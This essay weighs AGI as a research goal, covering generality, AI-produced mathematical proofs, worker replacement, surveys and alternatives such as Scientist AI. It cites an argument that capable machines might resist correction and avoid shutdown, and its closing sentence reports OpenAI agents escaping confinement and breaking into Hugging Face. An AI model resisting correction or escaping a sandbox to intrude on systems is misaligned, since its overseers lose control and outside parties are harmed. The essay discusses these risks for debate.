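"Generality debt" is named after technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that cause extra work later. Promising a general system can be such a shortcut, because it lets a developer put off deciding what the system is for. A hospital buying one needs to know which kind of generality it has, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of the term, including doing many predefined tasks, being trainable for any task, and coping with data unlike the training data.

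In a "goal lottery", luck or incentives decide what researchers pursue. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, while companies put their money into expert systems. Neural networks took off in the 2010s partly because chips good at parallel processing were already available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think incentives also explain why OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic value. A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gives this objection some support. Most respondents thought that public misconceptions about AI hinder research, and 74% of those said hype drives the direction of research, according to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*.

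The last trap, normalised exclusion, means leaving out the people AI affects and experts from other fields. In 2015 users found image-recognition software labelling Black people as gorillas, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report that the problem persisted more than eight years later. They think a project that promises to serve everyone should consult far more people than AGI developers do.

Most of these problems are older than the current enthusiasm for AGI and would probably outlast it. Researchers chase benchmark scores in every branch of machine learning, for example. Talk of AGI plausibly makes these problems worse, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues support this with examples and don't compare research groups that pursue AGI with groups that don't.

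### Levels of AGI as a reply

Defenders of the goal can answer that AGI needs a better definition. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one in *Levels of AGI* (2023), which replaces a single threshold with five levels of performance.

| Level | Performance across a wide range of non-physical tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
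| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The DeepMind team rated the 2023 version of ChatGPT as emerging AGI. They graded narrow systems separately, so a superhuman chess program does not count as general. They also graded autonomy on its own scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts alone, so someone can aim for expert-level ability without also aiming for a machine that works unsupervised.

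This answers much of the complaint about vagueness, though testers still have to choose the tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that such work reduces some of the problems and that a version of the goal might avoid them. They still reject the goal because they want the field to have many specific goals, and they think the words "general" and "intelligence" will attract hype however carefully researchers define them.

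Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would choose supporting and benefiting human beings if AI researchers must have one overall goal. That is a better aim than AGI, but it is at least as vague, and OpenAI already says that its AGI should benefit all of humanity. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue more convincingly for having many specific goals. The long neglect of neural networks shows how much a field can lose by backing one approach, and AGI developers could be making the same mistake.

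### Mathematics without understanding

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medalists published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but think companies harm mathematics by using those problems as a benchmark. They regard solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

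For generations, the number of solved problems in mathematics was a fair guide to how much people were learning. A mathematician who solved a famous problem usually had to find new ideas, and others then discussed and simplified the proof until eventually students could learn it from a textbook. AI can supply the solution without the rest of this process, so the number of solved problems can rise while understanding stays the same.

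The proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later is an extreme example. At five seconds a line, a person would need about 23,600 hours to read all 17 million lines, or nearly twelve years of full-time work. Lean can confirm that the proof is correct, but a mathematician can't learn from that why the hypothesis is true. The 76,000-line version, which appeared within a week of the original, would take about 106 hours at the same speed, so a proof that is too long to read at first may later be shortened enough to read.

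In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that the idea of understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, took decades and thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. These examples show that mathematics can function with some proofs nobody fully grasps, but not that it would do well if most proofs were like that.

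M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich, agrees with the medallists that understanding is the purpose of mathematics but thinks they don't criticize their own profession enough. Universities already judge mathematicians by how much they publish, and he finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. If he is right, the amount mathematicians publish was already a poor measure of their work before AI.

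The medallists don't all reject AI. Tao said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that he was excited by what AI could do for mathematicians. Akshay Venkatesh, a medallist who is not among the 25, was more worried that mathematicians would lose direct experience of understanding.

Nilsson's employment test could go wrong in the same way as the count of solved problems. Schools employ teachers so that children will learn, but a machine might raise Nilsson's score by doing every task in a teacher's job description even if the children learned less.

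### The expected gains

The oldest reason for building a thinking machine is to learn how thinking works. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* describes how Goertzel and others have built AI systems around global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain handles routine tasks automatically, but for new or complicated tasks its specialised parts need to exchange information through a shared workspace. If adding a workspace made a machine much better at unfamiliar tasks, that would be some evidence that brains benefit from one too.

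But a machine can match human performance while working quite differently, as Deep Blue did at chess. Most AI developers today care much more about how well a system performs than about whether it thinks as people do. So the scientific aim is a good reason to study human-like machines, but a weak one for scaling up language models as fast as possible.

The practical gains could be far larger. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* predicts greater abundance, faster economic growth and new scientific knowledge. Yoshua Bengio wants companies to stop making AI more capable, but his *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* also accepts that humanity could benefit immensely, including in health, if people can control the machines and get companies and countries to cooperate.

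These gains count in favour of AGI only to the extent that people couldn't get them more safely. AlphaFold, a narrow Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Amodei's hope of curing most major diseases within a decade may require something more general, because developing a drug also involves choosing what to study, designing trials and interpreting surprises. Nobody knows how much of that work narrow systems could do.

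### Replacing people or helping them

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, thinks imitating people is the wrong aim even if it succeeds. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argues that machines designed to match people will tend to replace them, while machines designed to do what people can't will tend to make them more productive. Workers whom machines can replace lose their power to bargain for higher pay, and eventually much of their political influence.

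He also thinks imitation sets the standard too low. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, people would have had free pottery and clothing but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the later rise in living standards came from doing things that nobody could do before.

Employers may choose to replace a worker even when helping her would create more wealth. Suppose a worker produces $50 of goods an hour and earns $30. For $20 an hour, her employer can rent either a machine that does her job or one that raises her output to $80. If the machine replaces her, she finds another job at $20. If it helps her, she negotiates a raise to $35. The employer makes $30 an hour by replacing her and only $25 by helping her, although their combined income would be $60 if he helped her and $50 if he replaced her.

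| Employer's choice | Worker earns | Employer keeps | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | $30 | $20 | $50 |
| Replace the worker | $20 | $30 | $50 |
| Help the worker | $35 | $25 | $60 |

The employer makes the most by replacing the worker, although the two of them together would make $10 an hour more if the machine helped her instead. Brynjolfsson adds that American tax law strengthens the incentive to replace workers by taxing wages more heavily than investment in machines.

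The difference between helping workers and replacing them is less clear in practice. Software that lets one accountant do the work of three helps her, but her two colleagues may lose their jobs unless clients start buying more accounting. Still, Brynjolfsson's argument counts strongly against using Nilsson's test as a target, because researchers who measure success by the share of jobs machines can do will naturally look for jobs to automate.

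### Waiting until people can control it

Many researchers who fear AI have no objection to AGI as an eventual goal but think people should first learn to control it. In their chapter for AAAI (2025), Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell explain why control could be difficult. People who give a machine an objective can easily make the same kind of mistake as King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Whatever its objective, the machine will be more likely to achieve it if it has plenty of resources and nobody switches it off. A machine more capable than people might therefore resist correction, even if nobody told it to protect itself.

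Conitzer and Russell also report progress that few researchers expected. Developers can now guide a model in plain English, for example by telling it to answer as a wise and peaceful person would. But Conitzer and Russell call present methods extremely brittle and question whether any of them is the right way to proceed.

Whether a researcher finds this argument convincing depends a good deal on how she pictures AI. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about safety for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* They fell broadly into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different objectives would all seek resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas, though people who think the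 danger is imaginary also have less reason to read about it.

Even people who agree about the danger may disagree about how long to wait. Suppose a year is worth 1 to humanity without AGI and 2 with it, and every year after a catastrophe is worth 0. Building AGI now has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, while waiting d years for better safety research would cut this to 5%. For someone who cares about the next N years, the expected values are

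build now: 0.9 × 2N

wait: d + 0.95 × 2(N − d)

Waiting is better if the delay, d, is less than N ÷ 9, where N is the number of future years a person counts. Someone who counts only the next 40 years should accept a delay of up to about four years, while someone who counts the next 1,000 should accept up to 111. A person with a dying parent and a person thinking about distant generations could therefore agree on all the risks and still disagree about a ten-year pause.

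If waiting didn't reduce the risk, neither of them should accept any delay. So it matters a great deal whether researchers can learn to control advanced AI without building it. Amodei thinks researchers learn a lot from working with the latest models. Bengio thinks that if humanity had a single mind, it would not run experiments with a serious risk of producing an uncontrolled AGI, but he recognises that humanity consists of billions of people, and of competing countries and companies.

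### Other objectives

Predicting the shapes of proteins, as AlphaFold does, is a good example of the specific goals that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend. Biologists already wanted to know these shapes, and they could check the predictions against laboratory measurements. But someone has to choose each goal and pay for each system, and a general model may have uses that nobody would have thought to fund.

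Keep The Future Human, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes building AI tools under human control instead of AGI. Aguirre thinks such tools could provide almost everything people want from AGI. He thinks the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. He would limit the computing power available for training and running AI, and he expects companies to respond by making smaller systems better and more specialised. They might, but customers also pay for autonomy, because an assistant that has to ask permission at every step saves them less time.

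Bengio's alternative is "Scientist AI", which he and his colleagues proposed in 2025. It would have no goals of its own and take no actions. One part would produce theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Scientists could use it to choose experiments. It could also supervise other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action would do harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high.

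The maximum risk allowed for any one action would have to be very low. If each permitted action had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 actions would be about 63%. A user could also turn the system into something like an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer, so removing the machine's own goals wouldn't protect people from a user with bad goals.

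Microsoft still wants to build superintelligence, but in a limited form. When Mustafa Suleyman, head of the company's AI division, announced "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025, he described systems that would work on particular human problems, stay within limits and leave people in control. One of his examples was medicine, where Microsoft had reported earlier that year that its diagnostic system solved about 85% of difficult published cases, while experienced doctors averaged 20%. The doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books, so the comparison exaggerates the machine's advantage, but patients do need accurate diagnosis. It is less clear whether Microsoft would accept a weaker product to preserve human control if its competitors did not.

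### What researchers prefer

The AAAI survey is the best evidence of how researchers rank these goals. Only 23% put the direct pursuit of AGI ahead of an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The other 77% don't necessarily oppose AGI, since a researcher might want it very much and still think that an acceptable balance comes first.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place. The condition for ending the pause was apparently strict, since RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes a halt until people can fully control AGI systems. RTInsights also reports that some opponents thought a halt couldn't be enforced, so they may have opposed it for that reason rather than because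 they thought it undesirable.

The two results are compatible. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% of them (77 + 70 − 100) put an acceptable balance ahead of AGI and also opposed a halt. This group evidently wants research to continue with different priorities.

The Decoder also reports that 82% of respondents wanted any AGI developed by a private company to be under public control. Some accounts of the survey describe this as public ownership, which is a stronger demand, because a government can control a power station through regulation without owning it. Either view is striking because private companies build the leading systems.

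These percentages may be based on fewer than the 475 people who took part, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. For example, only 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with a physical body. About a fifth of all respondents were students.

The American public appears more cautious. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% wanted superhuman AI to be built only after it is proven safe, or never. The Institute asked about building superhuman systems, whereas AAAI asked about research aimed at AGI, and a person can consistently support that research while opposing the building of superhuman systems.

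### Studying it and building it

The case for studying human-level AI is strong. Researchers can learn about human thought, find out which abilities machines lack, and develop ways to control machines. Much of this would be useful even if human-level AI never arrived. The goal is too vague to guide a whole field by itself, but researchers can use a definition with levels and pursue other goals alongside it.

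Building human-level AI now is much harder to justify. The benefits could be enormous, but developers don't yet know how to control such a system reliably, and narrower tools may provide many of the same benefits. The best argument for going ahead is that a less careful developer would otherwise build it first. That argument would be much weaker if rival developers agreed to wait and could check that the others were waiting.

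Studying and building often involve the same work. A company that trains a larger model to see what it can do is running an experiment, but it may also be creating a system it isn't ready to control. Whether the work counts as studying or building depends less on the model's size than on whether the researchers could stop the experiment and contain the result if it went wrong. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 after escaping the environment meant to confine them.
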